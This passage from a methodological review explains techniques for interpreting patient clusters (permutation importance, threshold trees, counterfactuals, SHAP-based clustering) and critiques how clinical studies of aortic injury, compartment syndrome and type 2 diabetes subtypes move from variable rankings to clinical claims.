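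Newer reviews cover other diseases and fewer studies, so they can't show a trend, and their findings are mixed. *PTSD subtypes and their underlying neural biomarkers* (2025) found that five of nine machine-learning studies had examined whether their clusters were reproducible, two of them in an independent dataset. In *Uncovering Phenotypes in Sensorineural Hearing Loss* (2025), two of seven studies had done no validation and one had used a bootstrap. *Unsupervised Clustering in Neurocritical Care* (2024) notes that reviewers have no established template for rating the quality of clustering studies, so these counts are partly a matter of judgement.

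*Machine Learning for Diagnosis and Differentiation of Central Disorders of Hypersomnolence* (2026), on disorders of excessive sleepiness, describes several studies that repeated their clustering on subsamples. Two others relied mainly on showing that the clusters differed on the variables used to form them.

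## Methods that explain the clustering without a separate classifier

A surrogate classifier is a second model fitted to explain the clusters, with its own training split, its own errors and its own way of dividing importance among correlated variables. Several methods do without it, either by testing the clustering rule directly or by building clusters simple enough to interpret.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main fault that remains |
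|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance for clusterings | The data and a rule for assigning patients to existing clusters | The change in assignments after shuffling a variable | Overlapping measurements hide each other |
| Neural rewriting of k-means | The cluster centres and one patient | A credit per variable for that patient's assignment | The credits inherit the scaling of the data |
| Threshold tree | The data and k | A new partition with a short rule for each cluster | The groups can differ a lot from the k-means clusters |
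| Counterfactual | One patient, the centres and the variables that may change | The smallest change that moves the patient to another cluster | The altered patient may be impossible |
| Unsupervised tree ensemble | The data | A similarity for each pair of patients and an importance per variable | Yes/no variables have an advantage |

### Shuffling a variable and reassigning the patients

Scholbeck, Funk and Casalicchio (2022), in *Algorithm-Agnostic Interpretations for Clustering*, adapt permutation importance so that the clustering itself takes the place of the classifier.

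1. Cluster the patients.
2. Shuffle one variable, or a group of variables, among them.
3. Assign each altered patient to one of the existing clusters by the clustering's own rule, which for k-means is the nearest centre.
4. Score the difference between the old and new assignments, and take the median over several shuffles.

These methods have no surrogate, so there is no need to check how well one reproduces the clusters. If k-means weights lactate and pH equally, pH can't get an importance score of 0 just because a surrogate tree split on lactate instead.

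The simplest score is the share of patients who change cluster. Scholbeck and colleagues point out that the largest cluster dominates this score, so they recommend choosing a score that suits the purpose and computing it separately for each cluster. Overall accuracy has a similar problem, since it would hide a variable that identified only the 13-patient heart valve cluster.

Overlapping measurements still distort the scores. Suppose lactate appears in the table three times, and k-means finds two clusters of equal size centred at (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1), with every patient exactly at one of the centres. Shuffling one copy changes some patients from (1, 1, 1) to (1, 1, −1). The new point is at squared distance 4 from its old centre and 8 from the other, so no patient changes cluster and each copy scores 0. Shuffling all three copies together moves about half of the patients to the other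 cluster, so scoring overlapping variables as a group helps here too.

Shuffling also creates patients with impossible combinations of values. This matters less here than with a surrogate, because the nearest centre is well defined for any combination, while a classifier's output for such a patient depends on arbitrary details of its training.

The bigger restriction is in step 3, because hierarchical and density-based methods have no rule for assigning a new patient to a cluster. The researcher would have to add one, such as copying the label of the most similar patient, and that rule would itself be a surrogate.

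Clustering the shuffled data from scratch avoids the need for such a rule, but Scholbeck and colleagues show that the clusters then change shape, and random starts add further differences. The method is therefore closer to the test of removing a suspected proxy variable and clustering again.

### K-means as a neural network

Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, explain a single patient's cluster assignment by rewriting k-means as a small neural network that produces exactly the same assignments. The network needs no training because the cluster centres determine all its weights.

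For a patient x in cluster c, the first layer computes one number for each competing cluster k:

$$h_k = \lVert x-\mu_k \rVert^2 - \lVert x-\mu_c \rVert^2 = 2(\mu_c-\mu_k)\cdot x + \lVert \mu_k \rVert^2 - \lVert \mu_c \rVert^2$$

Here μ stands for a cluster centre. This is the linear k-means score from the worked example with lactate, heart rate and creatinine, computed against each competitor in turn. The second layer combines the numbers into a soft minimum:

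$$f_c = -\log \sum_{k \neq c} e^{-\beta h_k}$$

The constant β sets how closely the result follows the smallest $h_k$. The score $f_c$ is the log-odds of belonging to cluster c in a version of k-means with gradual membership, so a score of 0 means a probability of one half. Kauffmann and colleagues then use layer-wise relevance propagation to divide the score among the units that produced it, working back one layer at a time until they reach the variables.

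The soft minimum gives the most weight to the nearest competing centre. The patient in the earlier example had a squared distance of 1.73 to centre 1 and 8.27 to centre 2, and lactate got five times as much credit as heart rate. Suppose there is also a centre 3, at a squared distance of 3.60, which differs from centre 1 only in having a heart rate of −0.9 instead of 0.8. Then $h_k$ is 6.54 for centre 2 and 1.87 for centre 3, and with β = 1 the score is 1.86. Centre 3 has about 99% of the weight in the soft minimum, so heart rate explains why this patient is in cluster 1 and not in the next most likely cluster, although lactate would still rank high in a comparison with the average patient.

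With plain k-means, a researcher can get the same information from the centres by hand. Rewriting the clustering as neural network layers is more useful when a neural network has first compressed the record, because the clustering layers can be added on top of that network. Castela Forte and colleagues warned that their surrogate might rely on different variables from their network. Working backwards through the network removes that doubt, provided the assignment depends on distances to centres. Kauffmann and colleagues also cover kernel k-means, which allows curved boundaries, but the first layer then grows with the square of the number of patients per cluster. They leave hierarchical and density-based clustering to future work.

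Scaling remains a problem because the weights are differences between cluster centres, so tripling a column's values still inflates its importance score. The analyst must also choose a propagation rule, much as they must choose how to fill in unknown values in SHAP.

### Clusters built as small trees

*Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2020) uses a threshold tree to define the clusters. The tree has k leaves, one per cluster, and each branch compares one variable with one cut-off. A patient's path through the tree therefore fully explains the assignment and involves at most k − 1 variables.

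The algorithm starts with ordinary k-means centres and one box containing all the patients. For every variable and every cut-off that leaves at least one centre on each side, it counts the mistakes, meaning the patients whom the cut would separate from their own centre. It makes the cut with the fewest mistakes, sets the separated patients aside, and repeats the search in each of the two new boxes until every box holds one centre. In an illustration with five clusters, the four cuts make 1, 2, 12 and 0 mistakes.

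A standard decision tree trained on the k-means labels chooses its cuts differently, and Dasgupta and colleagues show that its sum of squared errors (SSE) can be arbitrarily many times that of k-means. Suppose 500 patients lie very close to (−2, 0) on two variables, 500 others lie very close to (2, 0), and two unusual patients are at (−2, 100) and (2, 100). K-means with k = 3 puts the unusual patients together, with an SSE of about 8. The standard tree separates the two large groups first, which also separates the unusual patients from each other. With three leaves, one unusual patient has to share a leaf with 500 others, and the SSE rises to almost 10,000. This tree still assigns 1,001 of the 1,002 patients to their k-means cluster, so its accuracy as a surrogate is 99.9%. The mistake-counting algorithm cuts off the unusual pair first, because that cut makes no mistakes.

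Even the best threshold tree usually has a higher SSE than k-means. For example, three patients might each have two high (1) and one normal (0) out of three blood values, with a different value normal in each patient. Three other patients have the same pattern with low values (−1) in place of the high ones. K-means separates the high patients from the low ones with an SSE of 4. Any cut on a single blood value puts at least one patient on the wrong side, and the best such cut has an SSE of 7.5.

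Theorists call the worst such ratio over all datasets the price of explainability. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) extends this definition to other ways of measuring distance. For two clusters, Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the best single cut gives a sum of squared distances to the cluster centers at most 4 times that of the best k-means solution. For k-medians, which sums absolute differences instead of squares, the limit is 2.

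With more clusters, k-medians is essentially settled. *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (2023) proves that the price is at most

$$1 + \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{k-1}\right)$$

This gives 2 for two clusters and 2.83 for four. An algorithm that picks its cuts at random achieves this bound on average, and no algorithm can do much better, because some datasets force a price of about ln k. For k-means, the same paper lowers the upper bound to a multiple of k ln ln k, while the known lower bound is a multiple of k. *SpEx* (2025) still lists these as the best results. Earlier papers had come close to both bounds. *Near-optimal Algorithms for Explainable k-Medians and k-Means* (2021) constructs datasets with a price of order k/log k, and *On the price of explainability for some clustering problems* (2021) proves an upper bound that also grows with the number of variables.

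Such bounds matter little for a clinical study with three or four clusters, because they leave out the constant factors. Where Dasgupta and colleagues give the constants, their guarantee for three k-means clusters allows the tree's within-cluster sum of squares to be 50 times that of the original clustering.

Measured costs are far lower. Frost, Moshkovitz and Rashtchian (2020) found in *ExKMC* that threshold trees with k leaves cost 5% to 30% more than ordinary k-means on real and artificial datasets. Their own algorithm adds leaves to such a tree and lets several leaves share a cluster. It keeps the k-means centres fixed, labels each leaf with the centre that suits its patients best, and always makes the split that lowers the cost most, so the cost measured against those centres never rises as the tree grows. With 2k to 4k leaves, the trees came within 1% to 2% of k-means on eleven datasets,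 and the only exception was a collection of small photographs. According to *SpEx*, a tree with enough leaves can reproduce any k-means partition exactly, though it becomes harder to read. For four clusters, 2k to 4k leaves already means 8 to 16 rules.

A threshold tree can have an SSE close to that of k-means and still group patients differently. In the earlier example with 25 equally correlated variables, a tree with a single question put about 34% of patients in the wrong cluster. Its SSE is only 11% higher than that of k-means, because most of the variation lies within the clusters in both partitions, but the ARI between the two partitions is about 0.10. Clinical clusters with a silhouette near 0 are similar, so a study that uses a threshold tree should report its ARI with the original partition as well as its SSE.

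Low agreement with the original clusters matters less here than it does for a surrogate, as long as the study drops those clusters and uses the tree's groups as the phenotypes. The names, survival curves and rules then all refer to the same patients. This avoids the problem Parsons and colleagues had with their high-risk stroke cluster, whose raised mortality disappeared in the tree's version. The tree's cuts can still move when the sample changes, and if lactate and pH are both in the table, a few patients may determine which one the tree uses.

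### The smallest change that moves a patient

A counterfactual explanation describes how a patient would have to differ to belong to another cluster. For k-means, Vardakas, Pitoura and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for k-Means and Gaussian Clustering*, give an exact formula. Let v be the centre of the patient's own cluster minus the centre of the target cluster, and s the patient's linear score against that target. The smallest change that brings the patient to the boundary is

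$$\Delta = -\frac{s}{2\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

The patient from the earlier example has s = 6.54 and v = (1.5, 1.2, 0.3), so lactate would have to fall by 1.30 standard deviations, heart rate by 1.04 and creatinine by 0.26. When only lactate changed, as in the earlier calculation, it had to fall by 2.2. The researcher can also mark variables as fixed. If a pacemaker controls this patient's heart rate, holding it fixed changes the required falls to 2.10 in lactate and 0.42 in creatinine. Another setting moves the altered patient past the boundary and into the target cluster, where real patients are more common.

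In the formula, v depends only on the two cluster centres, so the changes have the same proportions for every patient who moves between those clusters. Only the length of the change, 1.68 standard deviations here, differs between patients. This length is worth reporting because a patient who needs a change of only 0.05 could have landed in either cluster.

Vardakas and colleagues also tested the use of a surrogate classifier. They gave two general-purpose counterfactual programs a logistic regression whose boundary exactly matched that of k-means. On all but the simplest datasets, the programs usually proposed larger changes than necessary, and some of their proposals did not reach the target cluster. One program took minutes per case, while the formula took less than a thousandth of a second.

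For algorithms without a usable formula, Spagnol, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Clustering Models*, search for counterfactuals by trial. A plain search checks only whether a candidate has reached the target cluster, so it has no direction while all the candidates fail. To guide the search, they add a score for how close each candidate is to the target cluster. In a diabetes dataset of 768 people, divided by k-means into three clusters, the plain search succeeded in 67% of 30 trials and the guided search in 90%. The version that works with any algorithm gets its score from a classifier trained on a fifth of each cluster, so it still uses a surrogate, but only to guide the search. Spagnol and colleagues did not test whether people find the explanations useful.

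These methods measure change mainly as distance, which ignores how variables move together. For example, a fall in lactate of 1.3 standard deviations with no change in pH may not occur in any real patient. The changes are also no guide to treatment, because lowering a value may move a patient to another cluster without changing the underlying disease.

### Importance from trees that never see labels

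A random forest normally needs labels to choose its splits. Sirocchi, Urschler and Pfeifer (2024), in *Feature graphs for interpretable unsupervised tree ensembles*, use forests that need none. Their splitting rule, which comes from population genetics, divides the average squared difference between patients on the same side of a cut by the average between patients on opposite sides. For six patients with values of 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 and 10, a cut between 3 and 8 gives a ratio of 2/50.3, or 0.04, and a cut between 2 and 3 gives 0.23. The first cut is better because its ratio is lower.

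After growing many such trees, the researchers count how often each pair of patients ends up in the same leaf. They use these counts as a measure of similarity to group the patients by hierarchical clustering. To find the important variables, they draw a network that connects variables according to how often, or how effectively, a split on one directly follows a split on the other. Variables at the centre of the network count as important, either for the whole dataset or for one cluster at a time. Sirocchi and colleagues applied the method to molecular data to find the top variables for each disease subtype.

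The importance therefore comes from the same trees that produced the similarities. Sirocchi and colleagues object to the surrogate approach because turning a clustering into a prediction problem can hide structure in the data if the labels represent it badly. The method also removes the scaling problem, since multiplying a variable by 3 leaves the ratio unchanged. But it is biased toward yes/no variables, because a cut on one leaves no differences on either side, so its ratio is always 0, the best possible value. In a table that mixes diagnoses with blood tests, the diagnoses could dominate the splits for that reason alone. The trees also do not explain the final hierarchical clustering, which is a separate step.

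### Clustering the explanations

Researchers can also reverse the order, first computing the SHAP values of an outcome model and then clustering patients on them. Lundberg, Erion and Lee proposed this to avoid having to choose units for the features. It needs no surrogate, because each cluster already contains patients whose predictions have similar explanations. But the clustering groups predictions, so the clusters can look sharp even when the patients themselves vary smoothly.

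In the earlier example where the output depends only on whether lactate exceeds 3, every patient above 3 gets a SHAP value of 0.7 for lactate, and everyone else gets −0.3. Even if lactate is smoothly distributed across patients, there are only two distinct SHAP values, so clustering them gives a silhouette of 1.

In *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot*, Lin and Fukuyama (2025) found the same effect in a simulation much like the one described earlier, in which two variables mainly determined the class. They drew the inputs evenly from a ten-dimensional box, so the inputs contained no groups. The SHAP values still formed four clear clusters, one for each combination of signs of the two variables. Lin and Fukuyama count this as insight that the raw data can't provide, but it is insight into the rule that produced the classes, not into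 any grouping of the inputs.

Zheng, Allam and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering of disease trajectories with explainable machine learning*, tested the procedure on 3,000 artificial patients with 30 independent, normally distributed variables. Cut-offs on a few of the variables defined the "phenotypes". Clustering the raw values failed, as expected, but clustering the SHAP values recovered the phenotypes almost perfectly. They then applied the procedure to 3,118 intensive care patients aged 65 or over, some of whom developed delirium, a state of acute confusion, after surgery. The four resulting groups were fairly stable. When they retrained the model with nine other random seeds and data splits, a median of more than 88% of patients stayed in the same group.

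Zheng and colleagues argue that clusters formed without an outcome may not match any clinically relevant category. That is a fair point if a hospital wants to know why its patients are at risk. But their groups would have been different with another outcome, and the groups can be no better than the model, which predicted delirium only moderately well, with an area under the curve of 0.743 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

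### A check in women with migraine

Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable machine learning reveals threshold associations and distinct phenotypes linking migraine features*, compared groups made from SHAP values with groups made from raw values, which few studies do. They trained boosted trees on data from 171 women in Hong Kong with episodic migraine to predict the volume of white matter hyperintensities, bright spots on a brain scan that often reflect damage to small blood vessels. K-means on the SHAP values gave three groups, named Age-Dominant (16 women), Cumulative Risk (59) and Migraine-Dominant (96).

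| Comparison with the SHAP-based groups | ARI |
|---|---|
| K-means on the raw values of age, attack frequency, attack duration and pain | 0.07 |
| Division by median age and median severity | 0.29 |
| SHAP values clustered again for the 87 women aged 38 to 60 | 0.92 |

The 0.07 shows that women with similar SHAP values mostly do not have similar ages and symptoms. Yang and colleagues conclude that the phenotypes cannot be reduced to age and migraine severity. However, the model used ten variables and the raw clustering used only four of them, so part of the disagreement comes from the choice of variables. K-means on all ten raw variables would have been a fairer comparison. The 0.92 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the SHAP values for the middle-aged women came from the same fitted model as before.

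The model explained 22% of the variation in hyperintensity volume, but only 10% when the researchers repeated variable selection inside each round of cross-validation. The groups' average silhouette was 0.271. Their mean Jaccard indices over 1,000 bootstrap samples were 0.64, 0.77 and 0.58, so only the Cumulative Risk group is stable by the customary thresholds.

The names also go beyond what the SHAP values support. None of them mentions household income, the second most important variable in the model. For the woman closest to the centre of the Migraine-Dominant group, attack frequency made the largest contribution of any migraine variable, and it raised the predicted volume by about 7%. The groups did differ in actual hyperintensity volume, with means of 0.59, 2.36 and 0.85 mL, but some difference was expected because SHAP values add up to the predicted volume. Yang and colleagues call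 the phenotypes hypotheses and say that nobody has tested whether they add anything to a simple division by age and severity.

### Exact explanations of an arbitrary cut

The methods that explain a given clustering can all be correct even when the patients form a single population, as when k-means splits one bell curve at 0. Shuffling the variable moves half of the patients to the other cluster, and the neural version gives the variable the entire importance score. A threshold tree reproduces the partition with one cut and does not increase the k-means objective. The counterfactual for a patient at 0.3 is a fall of 0.3, which moves the patient to the boundary.

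The same is true of competing partitions, such as the two k-medoids versions in the compartment syndrome study. Reassigning patients by each version's own rule would explain both partitions exactly but would give no reason to prefer one over the other.

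## From an importance ranking to a clinical claim

Even an exact ranking of variables only describes how the patients were divided. Doctors want to know what is wrong with a patient and what to do about it, and many papers go from the ranking to that answer in a sentence or two of the discussion. *Physiologic phenotypes in blunt thoracic aortic injury* is worth reading closely because it includes enough numbers for a reader to check each step.

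### Three groups of patients with a torn aorta

Blunt thoracic aortic injury is a tear in the body's largest artery, usually after a car crash. Surgeons grade it by anatomy, from a tear in the inner lining (grade I) to free rupture (grade IV). Patients with the same grade can have very different outcomes, so the researchers looked for groups of patients who were in similar condition on arrival.

They took eleven admission measurements for 1,375 patients from a trauma registry. These included the Glasgow Coma Score, which runs from 3 (deeply unconscious) to 15 (fully alert), and the Injury Severity Score, which summarises how badly the regions of the body are hurt. They filled gaps with medians, ran k-means with two to six clusters, and kept three because that gave the best silhouette score, 0.23. Then they removed the 292 patients who lacked more than half of the measurements and gave each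 of the remaining 1,083 the label of the nearest existing cluster centre.

| Median on admission | Stable (431) | Shock (398) | Neurologically Compromised (254) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | 131 | 101 | 102.5 |
| Heart rate | 88 | 110 | 104.5 |
| Lactate | 2.8 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| Glasgow Coma Score (middle half of patients) | 15 (12.5–15) | 14 (3–15) | 14 (3–15) |
| Deaths in hospital | 7.2% | 18.9% | 18.1% |

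Boosted trees trained on the labels classified 91.7% of the held-out patients correctly, with an ARI of 0.788. The mean absolute SHAP values were 1.16 for systolic pressure, 0.87 for lactate and 0.85 for heart rate, but only 0.14 each for temperature and the Glasgow Coma Score. Across 200 refits, the typical refit ranked the variables much like the original, with a rank correlation of 0.845.

### Checking the claims against the numbers

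High fidelity can't rule out that clusters are artifacts, as the bell-curve example showed. The researchers nevertheless conclude from it that the phenotypes are learnable patterns "rather than artifacts of the clustering algorithm". They come close to recognizing this limit when they describe the accuracy as expected, because the trees received the same variables as k-means. A comparison with null data would have been the relevant test.

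The researchers could also have done an easier check by clustering the 1,083 fuller records from scratch. For each of the 292 patients they later removed, they had filled in at least six of the eleven values with medians. Those records resembled one another for reasons unrelated to injury, but they helped to place the three centres. Reclustering without them would have shown how much this mattered. The researchers decided against it because the labels might drift, which they regarded as a threat to reproducibility. But if removing the sparsest records had moved many patients to another group, readers would have needed to know. Even among the 1,083, lactate was missing for 232, so about a fifth of the patients had the median for the second most important variable.

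The discussion also describes the SHAP analysis as "independent support" for the phenotypes. But the trees received only the data k-means had already used, so their SHAP values add no new information about the patients.

The 200 refits kept the cluster labels fixed, so they tested only the surrogate's stability. Even for that, the rank correlation of 0.845 is weaker evidence than it seems. With eleven variables, it means that the squared differences in rank add up to 34. The top three variables score so far above the others that they probably stayed on top in nearly every refit. If they kept their places, all the changes in rank were among the other eight, whose ranks then correlate at only about 0.60 with the original. The refits therefore support the top three, but the order below them, including the position of the Glasgow Coma Score, is uncertain.

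The researchers write in the abstract that perfusion and metabolic markers, "not anatomy alone", drive the phenotypes. But aortic injury grade was not among the eleven variables, so the ranking would be the same even if every patient in the Shock group had a free rupture and nobody else did. The only anatomical input, the Injury Severity Score, ranked near the bottom, but it covers the whole body, and 149 of the 1,083 patients had a median in place of their own score.

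The claim may still be true. The researchers cite earlier tools for predicting death that use physiological measurements alongside the injury grade, and these tools are better evidence for the claim than the ranking is. To test it on their own patients, they could have predicted death from the grade alone and then checked whether adding the phenotype improved the prediction.

The name "Neurologically Compromised" has the least support. The researchers describe the group's consciousness as "markedly depressed", but its median Glasgow Coma Score of 14 is close to normal, and the median and quartiles are identical to those of the Shock group. The two groups differ more clearly in lactate. When the Glasgow Coma Score then ranked low in importance, the researchers kept the name and argued that the score distinguishes one cluster without being informative across all of them. The failing-kidney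 cluster in the heart valve study showed that this can happen, but here the score hardly distinguishes the cluster from the Shock group, and the researchers themselves read the group's beeswarm plot as showing only that consciousness was "modestly lower".

They also took the low ranking as a sign that the phenotype is "integrative", combining brain and circulation. A high ranking would also have supported the phenotype, by confirming its name, so no result of the SHAP analysis could have counted against it.

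The study shows that blood pressure, lactate and heart rate account for most of how k-means divided these patients. Mortality, which the clustering did not use, was about two and a half times as high in two of the groups as in the third. The two high-risk groups had almost the same mortality (72 of 398 and 46 of 254, both 18.1%), so the three groups distinguish only two levels of risk for predicting death.

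Trauma teams already have a simple number for this, the shock index, which is heart rate divided by systolic pressure. Calculated from the medians in the table, it is 0.67 for the Stable group, 1.02 for Neurologically Compromised and 1.09 for Shock, and mortality rises in the same order. The researchers don't report whether the phenotypes predict death better than the shock index does.

They call the findings descriptive and hypothesis-generating, and acknowledge that the groups overlap and that the patterns may reflect the patients' other injuries rather than the aortic tear. These caveats are accurate, but the sentences about artefacts, independent support and anatomy, which are easier to quote, contradict them.

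### From separating groups to driving disease

Much of the confusion between importance rankings and clinical claims comes from two meanings of the word "driver". A variable can drive the assignment of patients to clusters, which is a fact about an algorithm, or it can drive a disease, meaning that changing the variable would change the course of the illness. Going from the first meaning to the second, and then to treatment, involves several claims that each need separate evidence.

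| Claim | Evidence it needs | In the aortic study |
|---|---|---|
| These variables separate the groups in this dataset | The cluster centres, or a faithful surrogate | Yes |
| The same groups form elsewhere | Fresh clustering of patients from other hospitals | Not tested |
| The groups have different prognoses | Outcomes that the clustering did not use | Yes, at two levels |
| The groups predict more than simple measurements do | A comparison of the two in new patients | Not tested |
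| A variable drives the disease | An intervention that changes the variable and then the outcome | Not tested |
| The groups need different treatments | A treatment effect that differs by group, preferably in a randomised trial | Not tested |

Lactate illustrates why the fifth claim doesn't follow from the first. A high lactate value identifies patients in shock very well, but clearing lactate from the blood would not restore oxygen supply to their tissues. Blood pressure is a more plausible treatment target. Both rank near the top, and the ranking doesn't show this difference.

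CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, an article from a research hub on causality in medical AI, describes a model that flags a patient as at risk of sepsis, with low blood pressure listed first in the explanation. A clinician would naturally infer that sepsis has lowered the patient's blood pressure. That may be right, but the explanation shows only that the model used blood pressure. In another of the article's examples, a model correctly classified a brain scan as showing a tumour, but the explanation showed that it had relied on the patient's eyeball. With patient clusters, getting from the explanation to a claim about disease takes another step, because the explained model predicts an algorithm's labels, not a disease.

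*Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction* (2026) notes that readers often mistake important features for causes of disease, and that authors sometimes describe them that way without noticing. This happened in the study of ARDS patients on ECMO, even though its researchers were trying to avoid it. Landoll and colleagues state in their methods that SHAP attributions are associations and "not causal or mechanistic drivers", but in the abstract they call kidney, liver and inflammatory dysfunction "critical determinants of survival".

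In that paper's second model, which predicted survival, lower arterial pressure in the ECMO circuit and larger breaths from the ventilator both went with better survival. Landoll and colleagues suggest that optimising the pressure could improve outcomes, whereas they interpret the larger breaths as a sign of lungs that are still elastic and do not recommend them. The statistical evidence was of the same kind for both settings, but recommending larger breaths would have contradicted the established practice in intensive care, where doctors have good reasons to keep breaths small. The pressure may equally be a marker, for example of sicker patients or of one make of pump, and survival did not differ significantly between the clusters built on ECMO settings after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

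The wording in *Clinical phenotypes and risk stratification for limb-threatening outcomes in acute compartment syndrome* is more consistent. Early transfusion ranked among the top variables for predicting amputation. The researchers describe it as a marker of severity and of the care patients received, and note that some transfusions may have come after surgery. They also say that the overlap between SHAP rankings and phenotype profiles "does not independently validate the cluster solution". The aortic researchers concluded the opposite from a similar overlap.

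Rankings can still help research on causes. *Artificial Intelligence Drives Advances in Multi-Omics Analysis and Precision Medicine for Sepsis* (2026) recommends using them to choose which genes, proteins or pathways to examine next in laboratory experiments, longitudinal studies or formal causal analyses. A ranking that leads researchers to the right experiment is valuable even if half of its top ten features turn out to have no causal role.

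### The same groups in other patients

The type 2 diabetes subtypes have had far more follow-up than most patient clusters. In 2018, Ahlqvist and colleagues clustered Swedish patients on age at diagnosis, body mass index, long-term blood sugar (HbA1c) and estimates of insulin production and insulin resistance. They found four subtypes: severe insulin-deficient, severe insulin-resistant, mild obesity-related and mild age-related diabetes. Patients in a fifth group had an antibody typical of type 1 diabetes.

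*Type 2 diabetes subtypes for precision medicine* (Mori, Herder and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to replicate the original four subtypes. Of 43 replication studies in one count, only 18 clustered new patients without fixing the number of type 2 subtypes at four in advance. Seven of those 18 found the original four. The other 11 found different subtypes or missed some, although four of the 18 lacked the insulin estimates that seem necessary for finding the insulin-resistant group.

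Clusterings with similar profiles can also place individual patients differently. In *Disease progression and treatment response in data-driven subgroups of type 2 diabetes*, Dennis, Shields and colleagues (2019) repeated the clustering in ADOPT, a trial of 4,351 newly diagnosed patients. The new clusters resembled the Swedish ones closely enough to be given the same names. But when the researchers assigned each patient to the nearest Swedish cluster centre, only 58% were assigned to the cluster of the same name.

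### Whether the labels add anything

The algorithm computes a cluster label from the patient's measurements, so researchers who have the measurements should ask what the label adds. The label might help a prediction model by summarising a complicated pattern, especially in a small dataset.

The compartment syndrome study tested this by training models on 120 clinical variables, with and without the five phenotype labels, and evaluating them on 387 patients from other hospitals. It measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not.

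| Outcome and test | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle necrosis, other hospitals | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Amputation, cross-validation | 0.906 | 0.906 |
| Amputation, internal validation | 0.936 | 0.937 |
| Amputation, other hospitals | 0.937 | 0.959 |

Predictions of muscle necrosis had hardly any room to improve, because blood markers of muscle damage probably already reflected the injury. The gain for amputation, from 0.937 to 0.959, is harder to interpret. The model without labels used XGBoost and the model with labels used LightGBM, a different boosted-tree program, with different weights for the rare outcome. The gain could therefore come from the program rather than the phenotypes. Only 42 of the 387 patients had an amputation, the confidence intervals overlap, and neither of the earlier tests showed a gain. Running the same program with and without the labels would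 have resolved most of this uncertainty.

The phenotypes' amputation rates were unstable too. In the training data, the "low-injury" phenotype had the lowest rate, 3.0%, and the "severe muscle-injury" phenotype had 15.1%. At the other hospitals the order reversed, with rates of 10.4% and 7.2% respectively. Each of these rates reflects only five amputations, so chance could easily explain the reversal, but it is a reason not to infer a phenotype's risk from its name.

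In diabetes, Dennis and colleagues compared the clusters with measurements that any clinic has, and the clusters did clearly worse. In the table, R² is the share of the variation that a model explains, and the C-statistic is on the same scale as the ROC-AUC.

| Prediction in the ADOPT trial | Clusters | Simple measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Change in HbA1c from year 1 to year 5 (R²) | 0.08 | 0.09, from age at diagnosis |
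| Onset of chronic kidney disease (C-statistic) | 0.58 | 0.90, from kidney function at the start |
| HbA1c on metformin (R²) | 0.15 | 0.35, from sex, age, body mass index and starting HbA1c |
| HbA1c on a sulfonylurea (R²) | 0.20 | 0.33, from the same four |
| HbA1c on a thiazolidinedione (R²) | 0.17 | 0.32, from the same four |

The kidney result is less impressive than it looks. Chronic kidney disease was defined as a filtration rate below 60, so patients who started just above 60 were likely to cross that threshold first. But the effect of starting kidney function matters because the insulin-resistant cluster had become known for its high risk of kidney disease, and in the trial data the clusters no longer differed in that risk once Dennis and colleagues adjusted for each patient's starting kidney function.

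As with the depression subtypes, the labels sharply separate similar patients. Mori and colleagues give the example of two women of the same age with the same blood results. The one with a body mass index of 30.0 belongs to the age-related subtype, and the one with 30.5 belongs to the obesity-related subtype. In a German cohort of 859 patients, the median certainty of the subtype assignment was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the same study, almost one patient in four changed subtype within five years of diagnosis.

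Later comparisons support the same conclusion, though less strongly. In a trial of patients with long-standing diabetes and heart disease, a standard risk score predicted cardiovascular events about as well as the subtypes did (C-statistics of 0.57 and 0.56, both poor), and a standard kidney classification predicted kidney events better (0.62 against 0.54). In a Norwegian population study, single risk factors such as HbA1c predicted complications at least as well as the subtypes did.

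Defenders of the subtypes mostly argue that they were not meant only for prediction. *Type 2 Diabetes*, a 2019 review, grants that simple measurements have practical appeal but sees possible benefits in recognising subcategories of disease. Ahlqvist and colleagues argue that the subtypes give "a more holistic view" than a separate model for every outcome. Some biological evidence supports this. Patients in the insulin-resistant subtype have more fat in the liver, and theirs is the only subtype not associated with genetic risk scores for impaired insulin secretion. A single label is also easier to discuss with a patient than five separate predictions.

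Mori and colleagues recommend subtypes for studying how the disease arises and prediction models for choosing treatment, which seems sensible. Dennis is a co-author of the review and Herder has co-written papers in favour of the subtypes, so the recommendation doesn't come from only one side of the debate. The biological findings would be stronger evidence for separate diseases if they changed abruptly at the subtype boundaries.

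### Whether treatments work differently in the groups

Patients with different risks don't necessarily need different treatments. A drug that cuts every patient's risk by a quarter helps high-risk patients most in absolute terms, but it is still the right drug for everyone.

Dennis and colleagues used finished trials to test whether the diabetes clusters respond differently to drugs. In ADOPT, which had randomised patients to metformin, a sulfonylurea or a thiazolidinedione, thiazolidinediones worked best in the insulin-resistant cluster and sulfonylureas in the age-related one. The researchers then turned these differences into a rule and tried it on 4,057 patients from a second trial, RECORD.

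1. Use the ADOPT results to predict each RECORD patient's HbA1c on each drug, once from the cluster and once from the four simple measurements.
2. Check whether the drug the patient received at random was the predicted best, or within 3 mmol/mol of it.
3. Compare HbA1c over three years between the patients who happened to get a recommended drug and those who did not.

Patients whose drug matched the cluster rule did better by 1.8 mmol/mol, compared with 3.9 mmol/mol for a rule based on sex, age, weight and one blood value. RECORD patients entered the trial with values between 53 and 75 mmol/mol, so even the better rule offers a modest benefit. Still, the clusters passed the test, and few phenotypes have been tested this way.

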